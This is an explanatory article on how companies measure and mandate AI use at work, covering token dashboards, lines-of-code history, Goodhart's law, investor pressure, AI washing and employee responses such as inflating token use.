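# Pressure to show productivity gains from AI at work, and the problems of measuring them by volume

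## What companies count when they measure AI productivity

Many companies now count how much each employee uses AI tools, and some treat the count as a sign of productivity. At Microsoft, internal dashboards track engineers' use of tokens, the small pieces of text (roughly three quarters of a word each) that AI models read and write and that providers charge for. One engineer there told Gergely Orosz (*The Pulse*, 2026) about asking an AI to prototype a feature the engineer never meant to work on, prompting it a few more times, and throwing everything away. The engineer did this to avoid appearing to use too little AI. The dashboard shows managers the tokens used but not that the work was discarded.

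Investors expect companies to profit from AI, so executives require employees to use it, and managers check compliance with whatever is easy to count. *What is tokenmaxxing?* (Bergmann, 2026), an IBM explainer, quotes IBM executive Neil Dhar on how organizations without real metrics set up rankings of AI use, until usage became "a proxy for value". In LeadDev's *AI Impact Report 2026*, a survey about AI in engineering teams, 26% of respondents reported major productivity gains. LeadDev's panel on the findings, *The real impact of AI on software engineering* (2026), reported that only 31% of organizations measured the impact effectively and 68% called the lack of clear metrics their biggest challenge.

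Productivity is output per unit of input. *Understanding Software Productivity* (Scacchi, 1995), a review of decades of attempts to measure it, gives lines of code per person-month as a typical ratio and notes that two such ratios are comparable only if both count the same kinds of things. If five engineers finish ten changes in a month, they produce two changes per engineer-month. If AI tools help them finish twelve, that figure rises by 20%, but output per dollar may still fall if the tools cost enough.

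Productivity is the ratio of output to input, and tokens are an input, like salaries. An engineer who uses twice as many tokens to make the same change in the same time is by definition less productive, but would rise in a ranking by token use.

### One change, from request to release

Most of what software companies count is a by-product of how developers coordinate. A program's codebase, its full text, may have millions of lines that hundreds of people edit at once, so they need a procedure that keeps them from breaking each other's work.

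Suppose customers of an online shop want the delivery date on their receipts. Someone files the request as an issue in a tracking system, and a developer picks it up. In a separate copy of the codebase, the developer adds a dozen lines to the part that prints receipts and saves them as a *commit*, a labelled set of changes. A test then fails for orders that ship in two parcels, so the developer fixes the problem in a second commit. Next, the developer opens a *pull request*, a proposal to add these changes to the shared codebase. In *code review*, a colleague reads the changed lines, asks questions and requests one change, which the developer makes in a third commit. The colleague approves, and the developer merges the pull request.

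Customers still get the old receipt until the next *release*, the version of the software that the company makes available to its users. That release may include two hundred other changes. The company can find out some weeks later whether fewer people are calling to ask where their parcel is, but it may not check.

The job produced three commits, perhaps fifteen lines of code, one pull request and a small share of one release. Another developer might have saved the same work as one commit, or split it into two pull requests, and the customer would not have noticed a difference.

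### The ladder of measures

The things that companies count form a ladder, from what goes into the work to what comes of it.

| Rung | What companies count | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Licences, queries, tokens | Whether the use produced anything |
| Activity | Lines of code, commits | Whether the code was needed, sound or kept; work that changes no code |
| Intermediate output | Merged pull requests | The size and worth of each change; whether users ever received it |
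| Final output | Releases | Whether anyone wanted or uses what is new in them |
| Outcomes | Use, revenue, reliability | How much of the result is due to AI, and how much to everything else |

Measures on the lower rungs are quick and easy to count, and software can assign them to a named person. Those on the upper rungs are closer to what a company wants, but they take longer to appear and depend on many people's work. A shop's revenue, for example, may rise because of the receipts, a price cut or Christmas.

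Commercial dashboards tend to measure intermediate steps rather than final results. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code and sells the AI coding tool Copilot, sorts its Copilot metrics into adoption, engagement, acceptance of the tool's suggestions, lines of code, and the progress of pull requests. The metrics don't include releases or revenue. One of its dashboards also calculates an "adoption multiplier" by dividing the average number of merged pull requests among engaged users by the average among "passive" ones. If engaged users average 20 a month and passive users 10, the multiplier is 2. GitHub presents this as the relative impact of deeper adoption, but the ratio doesn't show that Copilot caused the difference. The engaged group may contain more people whose job is to write code all day, and they would have merged more even without Copilot. The passive group can also include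 people who regularly consult Copilot's chat but apply no edits from it.

In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) compared token records with commits at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. They note that commit counts miss code quality and work such as review and design. They also know of no validated measure that connects what a company ships to improvements in its products and business.

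Some companies survey their developers instead, and the result then depends on what they ask. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,989 developers at the bank BNY Mellon about GitHub Copilot, which they then used mainly for suggestions and chat. Of those who answered, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with it, while around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between the two answers was only 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. A company that asked only about satisfaction would have reported a success, even though the answers about time saved would have given it doubts about renewing the licences.

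### How a coding agent uses tokens

The token total is the hardest of these counts to interpret without knowing how the tools work. A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes and runs code over many steps. A developer might type "add the delivery date to receipts". The agent's software sends this request to a language model along with standing instructions, and the model replies with a command, such as a search of the codebase for "receipt". The software runs the search, adds the results to a transcript and calls the model again. Because the model has no memory between calls, the software has to send the whole transcript each time, including the instructions, the request, the search results and later additions such as opened files and failed tests. Engineers call this material the context.

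The replies are short and the context keeps growing. If the first call sends *a* tokens and every round adds *b* more, then *n* calls send

*n·a + b·n(n − 1)/2*

tokens altogether. Take *a* = 10,000 and *b* = 2,000. After 50 calls the transcript is 108,000 tokens long, but the agent has sent 2.95 million. After 100 calls it has sent 10.9 million, almost four times as many for twice the calls. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes the same quadratic growth in real agent systems.

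Measurements from 2026 support this. In the JetBrains records, the median call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) found that re-read context made up 94.75% of all tokens in a set of coding sessions, while text written by the model made up 0.36%. Over a session, the re-read context per turn grew from about 70,000 tokens to 372,000. That study covered only a few dozen sessions, but *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports a similar pattern, with requests averaging about 480,000 input tokens, 99.3% of them repeated.

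Providers cache the repeated part of the input and charge much less for reading it again, as Bai, Huang and colleagues explain in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026). *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) puts the price at 5 to 10% of the price of new input. With 100,000 tokens of context, one trivial search can still cost as much as 10,000 new input tokens.

An engineer's total therefore depends heavily on habits that have little to do with results. In the worked example, a developer who makes 100 calls in one long session sends 10.9 million tokens, while one who starts a new session halfway through sends 5.9 million. Asking questions also uses many tokens. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* reports that stretches of work in which the developer only wanted to understand something used a median of 182,000 tokens, because the agent re-read its context whether or not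 it went on to do anything.

### Lines of code, the earlier easy count

Measuring work by volume predates workplace AI. According to *History of software metrics as a subject area* (1999), managers from the late 1960s routinely measured programmers' productivity by lines of code per month, and quality by defects per thousand lines. Lines were easy to count, and every project had them. Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) cites 1,200 lines of debugged code per person-year for Multics, an operating system built at MIT. Brooks also noted that each of those lines, written in the relatively modern language PL/I, was equivalent to three to five words of the older handwritten code.

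Counting lines of code can make programmers who use better languages look less productive, because the same job takes fewer lines. *Cross-language productivity comparisons*, a teaching text, describes a system that needs 5,000 lines in assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions, or 1,500 in the language C. If the assembly version takes ten months and the C version five, the assembly programmer writes 500 lines a month and the C programmer 300, although the C programmer finishes the same system in half the time.

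Programmers can also easily raise the count by adding lines the work does not need. Scacchi cites Barry Boehm, a pioneer of software cost estimation, who observed that a formatting tool can triple the length of a compact program just by changing its layout. Aker (1991), in *LOC Lines of Code debate*, an online discussion among programmers, recalled an airplane company that wanted a line count in every weekly report. One programmer at the company compared this to asking aircraft designers how many pounds of airplane they had designed that week.

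Andy Hertzfeld tells a story, reprinted in MacTrast's *Amazing Apple Anecdote*, in which Apple managers introduced a similar weekly form in early 1982. The programmer Bill Atkinson had just rewritten part of the graphics software, making it almost six times faster and about 2,000 lines shorter, so he entered −2000 on the form. A couple of weeks later, the managers stopped asking him to fill it out. These recollections are better evidence that programmers despised the measure than they are of how often anyone padded it.

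Lines of code proved difficult to replace as a measure. In the 1970s Allan Albrecht of IBM devised function points, a weighted count of what a program does, such as its inputs, outputs and files. By this measure, productivity in Albrecht's department tripled in five years. Scacchi doubts the result, partly because Albrecht managed the department and had told supervisors to collect the figures, which gave them a reason to favour programs that scored well. Boehm reviewed the alternatives and concluded that none was fundamentally more informative than lines of code per unit of time.

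Lines of code survived as a measure mainly because they are useful for planning. Larger programs take more effort, and the relationship is close enough to base cost models on. Coding Horror's *Diseconomies of Scale and Lines of Code* reproduces a table by the software author Steve McConnell in which developers average 3,200 lines a year on a 10,000-line project and 1,600 on a project of ten million lines. From these averages, a planner can expect the first to take roughly three person-years and the second 6,250. The same table gives a range of 2,000 to 25,000 lines a year for the small project, which is far too wide for judging one person. The planner's figures also come from finished work, where most programmers had nothing to gain from extra lines, and a manager who rewards lines gives them a reason to write more.

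### Goodhart's law

Economists met the same problem in monetary policy. In the 1970s central banks set targets for the growth of the money supply, relying on statistical relationships that had held in the past, and the relationships broke down. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, discussed the British experience at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia published the papers in 1976. In a later recollection, reproduced in the blog post *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he allows that the oil shock and other disturbances of 1973–74 would have weakened the relationships anyway, but says the breakdowns looked most extreme in the measures that the authorities had chosen as targets. This led to his remark, meant as a throwaway joke, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...".

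The familiar wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The article takes an idea about economic statistics and applies it to institutions that know what their auditors are looking at.

Goodhart's law applies to counting AI tokens. While nobody ranks engineers by tokens, heavy use is a fair sign that someone has worked AI into their job. Once a ranking matters, the heavy users also include people like the engineer at Microsoft, and the total no longer separates the two groups. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways a measure can break down like this. How fast it happens depends on how easily people can raise the number without doing the work. Token counts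 are about as easy to raise as any number, since an agent can consume tokens unattended. Padding a pull request is a little harder because a colleague has to approve it, and revenue is harder still to fake.

### Who can see what

The law matters most when the person being measured knows much more than the person reading the measure. Employees know what each AI session was for and whether they used the result, but they often cannot tell what their managers do with the count. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon staff heard that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but that several worried that managers watched it anyway.

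Managers see counts for each person. In May 2026, *Amazon employees giving AI 'unnecessary tasks' to inflate token use*, in National Technology News, reported that Amazon had restricted these statistics to each employee and their manager, after earlier posting them for whole teams. Managers can also read the merged code if they have time, but they usually cannot see the AI sessions. According to Agarwal and colleagues, AI providers do not share session content by default, and few companies record it. At Meta, however, Orosz reports that employees can look up each other's prompts, and that anyone who does so finds throwaway work near the top of the token ranking.

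Executives see AI spending, company-wide averages, releases and revenue, but have no record that connects the spending to the revenue. They are also under pressure to show that connection. LeadDev's *The struggle to prove AI productivity gains* (2026) describes boards that used to ask whether teams had adopted AI and now want tangible output from it.

Investors are furthest from the work. They have only the published accounts and what executives tell them, so they can see sales, profits and perhaps total spending on AI. They have to ask executives how much of the profit AI produced, and most executives have not measured it either.

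## How investor expectations become pressure to show AI gains

The price of a share depends on the profits investors expect years from now, so AI can raise a company's value before it changes anything inside the company. Suppose a company will pay its owners $100 million next year, investors want an 8% annual return, and they expect the payments to grow by 3% a year. A standard valuation formula divides next year's payment by the difference between the two rates, which gives a value of $2 billion. If investors come to believe that AI will lift growth to 4%, the value rises by a quarter, to $2.5 billion. If they stop believing it, the value falls back to $2 billion.

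In a 2026 survey of more than 500 institutional investors by the consultancy BCG, 87% expected AI to improve companies' fundamentals materially within two years, although 56% thought the market was too optimistic about AI. Share prices have moved with such expectations. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) ranks shares by how strongly their returns follow a measure built from data on AI consumption. The most exposed shares earned more between January 2024 and April 2026, especially around releases of major AI models. AI news can also lower share prices. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), an exploratory study of a few events, found the sharpest falls in February 2026 among firms whose revenue AI threatened most directly.

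Investors cannot watch the work, so they judge a company by what it shows them. In BCG's survey, 77% of investors said they evaluate companies' AI strategies and consider it critical that managers have a clear and compelling AI narrative. Only 57% thought that companies reported appropriately on AI. Executives therefore need something to report, and much of it depends on what staff do. For example, a CEO can't truthfully announce that nine in ten engineers use AI every week unless they do. Korn Ferry's *Use AI on the Job—Or Else* describes how this pressure reaches staff. Bryan Ackermann, the consultancy's head of AI strategy, attributes the spread of AI use as a category in performance reviews to "a massive push to prove that AI investments made sense". This is his impression of employers, and it is not backed by figures on how many of them have that motive.

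### Three theories of why executives supply the signals

Investors know that executives exaggerate, so exaggeration might seem pointless. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed with a mathematical model why it can persist anyway. In the model, managers can raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, for example by spending less on looking after clients. Investors see the earnings but not how managers reached them. Raising this year's earnings by *b* costs *c(b)* next year, and each further dollar costs more than the last. Let *r* be the return that investors require, *π* the fraction of their shares that managers will soon sell, and *α* the weight that investors give to current earnings when they forecast later ones. Managers keep borrowing from next year until the cost of the last dollar is

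*c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − π) · (1 + πα/r)*

If managers don't care about the current share price, *π* is zero and they stop borrowing when an extra dollar this year costs 1 + *r* dollars next year, because borrowing beyond that point destroys value. With *r* = 10%, *π* = 10% and *α* = 0.2, they keep borrowing until an extra dollar this year costs $1.47 next year, even though the owners lose money whenever it costs more than $1.10.

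In the model, investors know how much managers inflate earnings and subtract that amount. They would subtract it from an honest manager's earnings too, so if one manager stopped inflating, investors would underestimate that company's earnings. Managers would all be better off if none of them inflated earnings, but no manager gains by being the only one to stop.

Stein wrote about earnings, but the same trap can arise with any signal if investors cannot see how it is produced. If they assume that every company overstates its gains from AI, a company that reports honestly looks like a laggard. Under Stein's model, the pressure should be greatest when executives want to sell shares they own, when the company must soon raise money, or when it fears a takeover. The damage should fall on things the accounts do not show separately, which in software could include careful code review and the training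 of junior developers. Aghion and Stein (2008) add that investors shift their emphasis over time, for example between a company's growth and its profit margins, and study how these shifts interact with companies' strategies. A new emphasis on AI could work in the same way.

The economist Michael Jensen, whose view Stein disputed, thought market pressure was healthy because it stops managers from spending owners' money on pet projects. Pressure to show returns could make companies abandon AI pilots that produce nothing useful, but that depends on whether investors can distinguish real returns from those that only look good.

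Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) explains why managers may copy each other against their own judgment. In the model, able managers tend to receive the same information because it partly reflects the truth, while poor managers receive noise. A manager who makes the same decision as others therefore looks able, and if everyone's investment fails, the failure looks like bad luck. By this reasoning, a CEO who privately doubts AI would still adopt it once rivals had.

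Surveys show the fear that this theory assumes, but not the private doubt. In Cisco's *How CEOs see AI in 2026*, a survey of 2,500 CEOs, 65% feared that their business was missing opportunities by investing too little. The World Economic Forum (2026) reported that in a BCG survey, more than half of executives below the CEO thought the CEO or board should resign if an inadequate AI strategy lost the company market share to competitors. These attitudes make it risky for a CEO to hold back on AI while others invest. But ordinary competition would also produce them if rivals really were gaining from AI.

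Sociologists offer an explanation that does not depend on share prices, which is that organizations want to appear legitimate. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt practices that others consider proper, whether or not these help with the work, and then keep them separate from the work so that neither disrupts the other. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell attributed the growing similarity of organizations to the demands of powerful outsiders, the shared training of professionals, and imitation under uncertainty. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) similarly argues that pressure to appear "AI-enabled" often leads companies to use AI symbolically. If legitimacy is the motive, AI mandates should also appear in government agencies and family firms, and managers are likely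 to be slow to check whether the tools help, because a bad result would be embarrassing.

Executives admit to trade-offs of the kind Stein described. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives. To meet an earnings target, 80% said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if that sacrificed a small amount of value. The answers concern hypothetical choices about earnings and predate generative AI by many years, but the executives had little reason to make themselves look more shortsighted than they were.

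### How much pressure chief executives report

The share of CEOs who report pressure over AI depends a good deal on what they are asked. Kyndryl, which runs other companies' computer systems, surveyed 3,700 executives, and Fortune (2025) reported that 61% of the CEOs felt more pressure to show returns on AI than a year before. BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026) reports that half of 640 CEOs said their "job stability" depended on getting AI investments and strategy right by 2026. In a Harris Poll survey for Dataiku, which sells AI software, 80% of CEOs believed their role would be at risk by the end of 2026 if their AI strategies failed, according to Fair Play Talks. That question assumes the strategy fails, and many CEOs would expect trouble after the failure of any important strategy. All three sponsors sell technology or advice, so they stand to gain business when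 CEOs worry about AI.

Another BCG survey, on what causes CEOs stress, suggests less pressure. Getting bottom-line value from AI ranked ninth among 11 causes, well below growth and costs. Roughly one CEO in four said stakeholders were pressing them hard to produce that value within six months. This is compatible with Kyndryl's result, because pressure can rise for most CEOs while being high for only a few. BCG expects pressure to increase, partly because CEOs have made public commitments on AI that boards can later hold them to.

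Many investors expect quick returns from AI. For *Scaling AI for Success*, the advisory firm Teneo asked more than 350 CEOs of public companies and 400 institutional investors when they expected a new AI initiative to show a positive return. Six months or less was the answer from 53% of investors, compared with 16% of CEOs at large companies. But 52% of CEOs at mid-sized companies also expected a return within six months, so the mismatch Teneo emphasizes is confined to large companies.

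Investors can want quick returns from AI without wanting companies to do more with it. In BCG's investor survey, 37% thought companies' AI spending was too aggressive and 22% thought it too conservative. When forced to choose, 37% preferred long-term growth and 13% preferred near-term results. Many of these investors would presumably welcome an honest account of a slow start. But an executive who has not measured AI's effects cannot give one, and finding a flattering number is quicker than measuring them.

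### What companies say, and how share prices respond

Executives mostly make their case on earnings calls, where they present quarterly results to investors and analysts. Butters (2026), in *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing “AI”*, found the term “AI” in 337 of 498 calls by large US companies between mid-March and mid-June 2026. The five-year average was 164 calls.

Little of this talk is about results. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) used a language model to sort the sentences about productivity in about 490,000 calls from 2000 to 2025. By the end of 2025, roughly 15% of those sentences also mentioned AI. About 95% of those that mentioned AI referred to future gains, compared with three quarters of the other productivity sentences, and the pattern was the same in 2025 as in 2023.

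Figures for AI's effects are even rarer. *When will AI start boosting corporate earnings?* (2026) reports Goldman Sachs's finding that 11% of S&P 500 companies quantified AI's effect on a particular use in the second quarter of 2026, and 2% quantified its effect on earnings. The companies with productivity figures had not grown their earnings significantly faster than the others. Earlier in the year, Fortune (2026) reported a median gain of about 30% among companies that had measured specific tasks. But the companies chose the tasks, and they have little reason to announce disappointing results. According to Sherwood News, Goldman's analysts also found it hard to isolate AI's contribution because many companies group it with other automation.

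Talking about AI may nevertheless lift a company's share price, at least for a while. In *AI Washing*, Li (2025) compared what 721 US companies outside the technology industry said about AI with what they did, from 2016 to mid-2024. Li measured talk by the AI terms in executives' prepared remarks, and action by the share of jobs with AI terms in their descriptions. When a company talked more about AI, its shares beat the market over the three days around the announcement. Companies with more AI jobs had no such gain. Extra talk did not predict extra AI jobs over the next two years. Over the next nine to twelve months, companies that talked about AI but had no AI jobs in the following four quarters did worse than other companies that talked about it.

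Executives' pay mattered too. Li compared companies whose CEOs had the most wealth tied to the share price with those whose CEOs had the least, before and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. AI talk rose by about 0.9 standard deviations more in the first group than in the second, but AI jobs rose by less than 0.1 standard deviations more. This is close to what Stein's model predicts. But Li counted only talk about in-house AI work, so the result is weak evidence about companies that buy AI tools for their staff. The data also end before coding agents came into wide use.

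Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, found a similar rise and fall in China. They scored listed companies on the AI terms in their reports and on how exaggerated an AI model rated their investor slides. High scorers' shares did unusually well for three to six months after disclosure and unusually badly from six to twelve months. The gap between what companies said about AI and what they invested in it was wider at those short of funding. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) cites evidence that inflated claims cluster just before companies issue new shares, when their share price matters most to them.

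Investors also react to talk with substance. In *Research in Commotion*, Soto measured how closely remarks on calls resembled leading AI research papers, and found that closer resemblance was associated with an immediate rise in a company's market value relative to its assets.

Simple comparisons of share prices are much less reliable. Butters reports that between the end of March and June 2026, share prices rose by an average of 12.7% at companies citing AI and 2.6% at the others. One quarter earlier, FactSet had found the reverse, with average rises of 1.5% at companies citing AI and 5.6% at the others. Even if share prices consistently rose after AI announcements, that would not show that managers were serving long-term owners. Stein pointed out that managers who reject too many worthwhile projects announce only the very best ones, which investors rightly welcome.

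### Companies that sell AI and companies that buy it

ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) quotes Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang as saying, "if your $500K engineer isn't burning $250K in tokens, something is wrong." Nvidia makes the chips that run much of the world's AI, so it gains when engineers anywhere use more tokens. An employer who followed Huang's advice would spend $750,000 per engineer instead of $500,000, so each engineer's output would have to rise by more than half to lower the cost per unit. Huang's token budget comes to almost $21,000 a month per engineer. By comparison, the median company paid $12 a month per employee for AI in July 2026 and the top tenth of spenders paid $650, according to the spending index that Goldman cites, though those averages include employees who never write code.

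Huang could still be right about some engineers. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". That would be a bargain at double the cost, but one executive's estimate about his best engineer is weak evidence for setting anyone else's token budget.

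Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have invested heavily in AI and also employ tens of thousands of people who can use it. Roytburg reports that these three and Alphabet were on course for about $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, and that a rise in Anthropic's valuation accounted for nearly half of Amazon's profits in one set of results. Companies like these have to convince investors that customers will use the full capacity of their data centres, and heavy use of AI by their own staff helps them do so. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, doubts that these companies supply a disproportionate share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue.

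A bank or a retailer has no such stake, so the tokens it uses are only an expense. So far the sellers have done much better. Goldman Sachs' *Will the Corporate Investment in AI Pay Off?* (2026) describes record profits at chipmakers, while most other companies in the AI business had yet to make money from the technology. Lichtenberg's *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (2026) reports that in October Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo found "zero financial payoff" outside Big Tech. Investors seem to have noticed the difference. Goldman's strategists observed in August 2026 that markets rewarded the companies that supply AI infrastructure and avoided bets on which others would capture the productivity gains. For the CEO of a company that buys AI, then, talking about it may now do more to keep the company from looking left behind than to raise its share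 price.

### How productivity figures can rise without more output

One popular measure is the share of code that AI writes. On Alphabet's earnings call in October 2024, CEO Sundar Pichai said that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. This share shows investors how much of the code came from AI, but it can rise without any improvement in the software. If a team produces 10,000 lines a month and AI writes 2,500 of them, the share is 25%. If the engineers let AI write 6,000 of the same 10,000 lines, the share rises to 60% and the software is identical. If the AI is also wordier and uses 9,000 lines to do the work of those 6,000, while people still write 4,000, the share reaches 69%.

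Another method multiplies the hours that employees save by their pay. *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a BCG survey of nearly 12,000 frontline workers in which 42% said that regular AI use saved them eight hours a week. At that rate, 420 people at a company with 1,000 employees would save 3,360 hours a week. Over 48 weeks at $60 an hour, the calculated saving would be $9.7 million a year. If those employees go home earlier or spend longer on email, the company produces the same amount as before, pays the same wages and also pays for the AI. A 10% pay rise for everyone would increase the calculated saving to $10.6 million. In the same survey, half of the respondents did not use the saved time for other strategic projects, and 66% had received little or no guidance on how to use it.

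Companies sometimes publish a single total for their gains from AI. Banco Santander reported €194 million of AI-related business value for the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Companies Report AI Gains, but Most Do Not Quantify the Payoff* (2026). "Business value" is not a standard line in a company's accounts. To check such a total, an investor would need to know how much of it came from revenue, lower spending and time saved, and what the company assumed would have happened without AI.

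Companies can also offer layoffs as evidence of gains from AI. In a survey cited by Fortune (2026), 69% of executives said their companies were already conducting AI-related layoffs. A company with 1,000 employees might make 100,000 units a year, then lay off 100 people when demand falls by a tenth and make 90,000 units. If each job cost $100,000 and the company attributes the layoffs to AI, it can report $10 million of AI savings, although each remaining employee still makes 100 units a year. Companies have a reason to attribute layoffs to AI, because needing fewer people sounds healthier than having fewer customers, and outsiders can seldom check. Even when AI really has replaced the workers, the company still has to subtract the price of the AI from what it saves on wages.

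### Enforcement against AI washing

AI washing means exaggerating or inventing a company's use of AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, announced early cases in March 2024 against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Together they paid $400,000 to settle charges that they had misdescribed their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, whose system took orders at drive-through restaurants. According to the SEC, Presto had claimed to eliminate human order-taking when most orders still needed a person. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, who had raised more than $42 million as founder of the shopping app Nate. They alleged that people overseas did most of the purchasing that the app attributed to AI.

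These cases concerned what a product or service did, which investigators can establish. A claim that AI will make a company's own staff 30% more productive is much harder to disprove. US law also protects companies from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements that come with adequate warnings, and nearly all the AI sentences in the St. Louis Fed's sample are forward-looking. The SEC can still bring cases over such statements, but it would have to show that the executives misled investors, which optimism alone does not prove. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* points out that companies can also evade automatic detectors that rely on keywords by using generative AI to reword their reports.

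### If executives believe the gains are real

Executives may also push AI because they think it works. BCG asked the 640 CEOs in its survey which statement best described how they felt about investing in AI. In every region, more chose confidence that AI would pay off than pressure to act or risk falling behind (44% against 26% in the UK, 52% against 23% in the US and 76% against 3% in India). CEOs may tell pollsters what they tell investors, but many have also invested accordingly. The St. Louis Fed cites research in which companies that spoke positively about AI had substantially higher investment growth by 2025, though the largest technology firms accounted for much of it. Poor results so far need not shake this confidence, since returns can dip before they rise. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found this pattern, known as a "J-curve", in the profits of companies that had integrated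 AI deeply.

On this view, habit keeps workers from using AI, and a usage target could be a crude but sincere attempt to get them past the first few weeks. Luria, who criticized Amazon's reported ranking of employees by token use, also told Roytburg that most people will not try something new without an incentive. Paul Fogel of Korn Ferry sees the most reluctance among people who have spent a career on one skill, such as software developers. Some workers may also resist out of self-interest. In its report on workers who sabotage AI projects, Fortune calls their behaviour not irrational, given how many executives report layoffs.

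Both motives can operate in the same executive. Surveys of executives will not distinguish them, but what companies do with their measurements might. An executive who wants staff to learn a useful tool has reason to test whether it helps, to stop padding (AI use whose only purpose is to raise the count), and to drop the target once use is routine, while one who needs a number for the next earnings call can stop at counting use. LeadDev's finding that most organizations do not measure AI's impact effectively fits the second motive, but good measurement is also difficult.

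The timing of mandates would also help show why companies introduce them. A mandate introduced shortly before a company sells shares suggests signalling to investors, while one that follows a successful internal trial more likely reflects a belief that AI works. Li's results on CEO pay favour signalling, but they concern what executives say on calls, not what they require of staff.

A good test would be to compare listed companies with private ones of similar size in the same trade. Stein's model predicts stricter AI mandates at the listed companies, but if the mandates come from sincere belief in AI, there should be no difference. Equally strict mandates in government agencies, which have no shares to sell and few competitors, would support the sociologists' explanation. Comparing mandates before and after a company goes public would be an even better test, because the staff and tools stay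 much the same while the audience for the company's numbers changes.

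## How companies require and count AI use, and how employees respond

An AI mandate is a requirement from management to use AI or to reach a productivity target with it. The mildest mandates only state an expectation, while the strictest put an employee's promotion or job at risk. Many companies check compliance with usage metrics, which measure how much someone uses AI regardless of what they produce with it.

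### From expectation to dismissal

In a memo of April 7, 2025, Tobi Lütke, CEO of the e-commerce company Shopify, told all employees to learn to apply AI to their jobs. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *No AI, no job* reports that teams also had to show why AI could not do a job before asking to hire someone, and that AI became part of the performance and peer review questionnaires. According to Gergely Orosz, each employee's profile on the internal wiki also shows how much they spend on tokens. Farhan Thawar, the head of engineering, told Orosz about celebrating heavy users and mentioned no penalty for light ones.

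Other chief executives issued similar memos that spring. Luis von Ahn of the language-learning app Duolingo announced that AI use would count in performance reviews and that the company would hire people only for work it could not automate. Three weeks later, after an outcry, he wrote that he did not see AI as replacing what employees do. Duolingo's chief engineering officer asked engineers to try AI first on every task and to spend a tenth of their time, about four hours a week, learning the tools. Micha Kaufman of Fiverr, a marketplace for freelancers, expected employees to double or triple their output.

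Google's policy became stricter within about a year. In 2025 a spokesperson denied that AI use counted in performance reviews, according to Entrepreneur's *Google Reportedly Told Its Staff to Use AI More*. By early 2026, managers had told some staff outside engineering that it would count, according to People Matters' *Google increases pressure on employees to adopt AI*, which cites Business Insider. Some employees described informal quotas for weekly use. Google's spokesperson now said that managers had discretion to evaluate people on their use of AI, so the consequences of a low rating for AI use depend on the manager.

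Meta's head of personnel, Janelle Gale, told staff in 2025 that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026. eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026) reports that the assessment influences promotions and bonuses, and that the company tracks AI adoption across teams on dashboards. A Meta spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, disputed part of this in IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI*, saying that reviews depend on the impact the tools generate, not on how much people use them. But managers who cannot measure impact may use the adoption figures instead. eWeek also mentions internal surveys that found many Meta engineers were not using the tools consistently, which suggests that the company wanted more use as well as more impact.

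Some companies instead track the share of code that AI writes, a figure Google also gives investors. An engineer at a Fortune 500 technology company told WBUR's *Why the tech world is ‘tokenmaxxing’* (2026) that her employer tracks this share in the code it ships, and that "the higher that percentage, the better". She thought the AI's code was more bloated than what a person would have written.

The consulting firm Accenture told associate directors and senior managers that they could not be promoted to leadership without "regular adoption" of its AI tools, according to Rediff's *AI Skills Enter Employee Performance Reviews* (2026).

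Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, sets a minimum dollar amount for employees to spend on AI tools each month. An engineer there told Orosz in spring 2026 that a small program on work computers shows employees their own token spend, updated every 15 minutes, and the minimum the company expects. The minimum was then $100 for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and $70 for Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. Employees can also look up what any colleague spends. Orosz summarizes the message to staff as "spend $170 a month or be flagged", but does not say what happens to those who are flagged. Salesforce also had monthly maximums of $250 for Claude Code and $170 for Cursor, which engineers could exceed by pressing a button.

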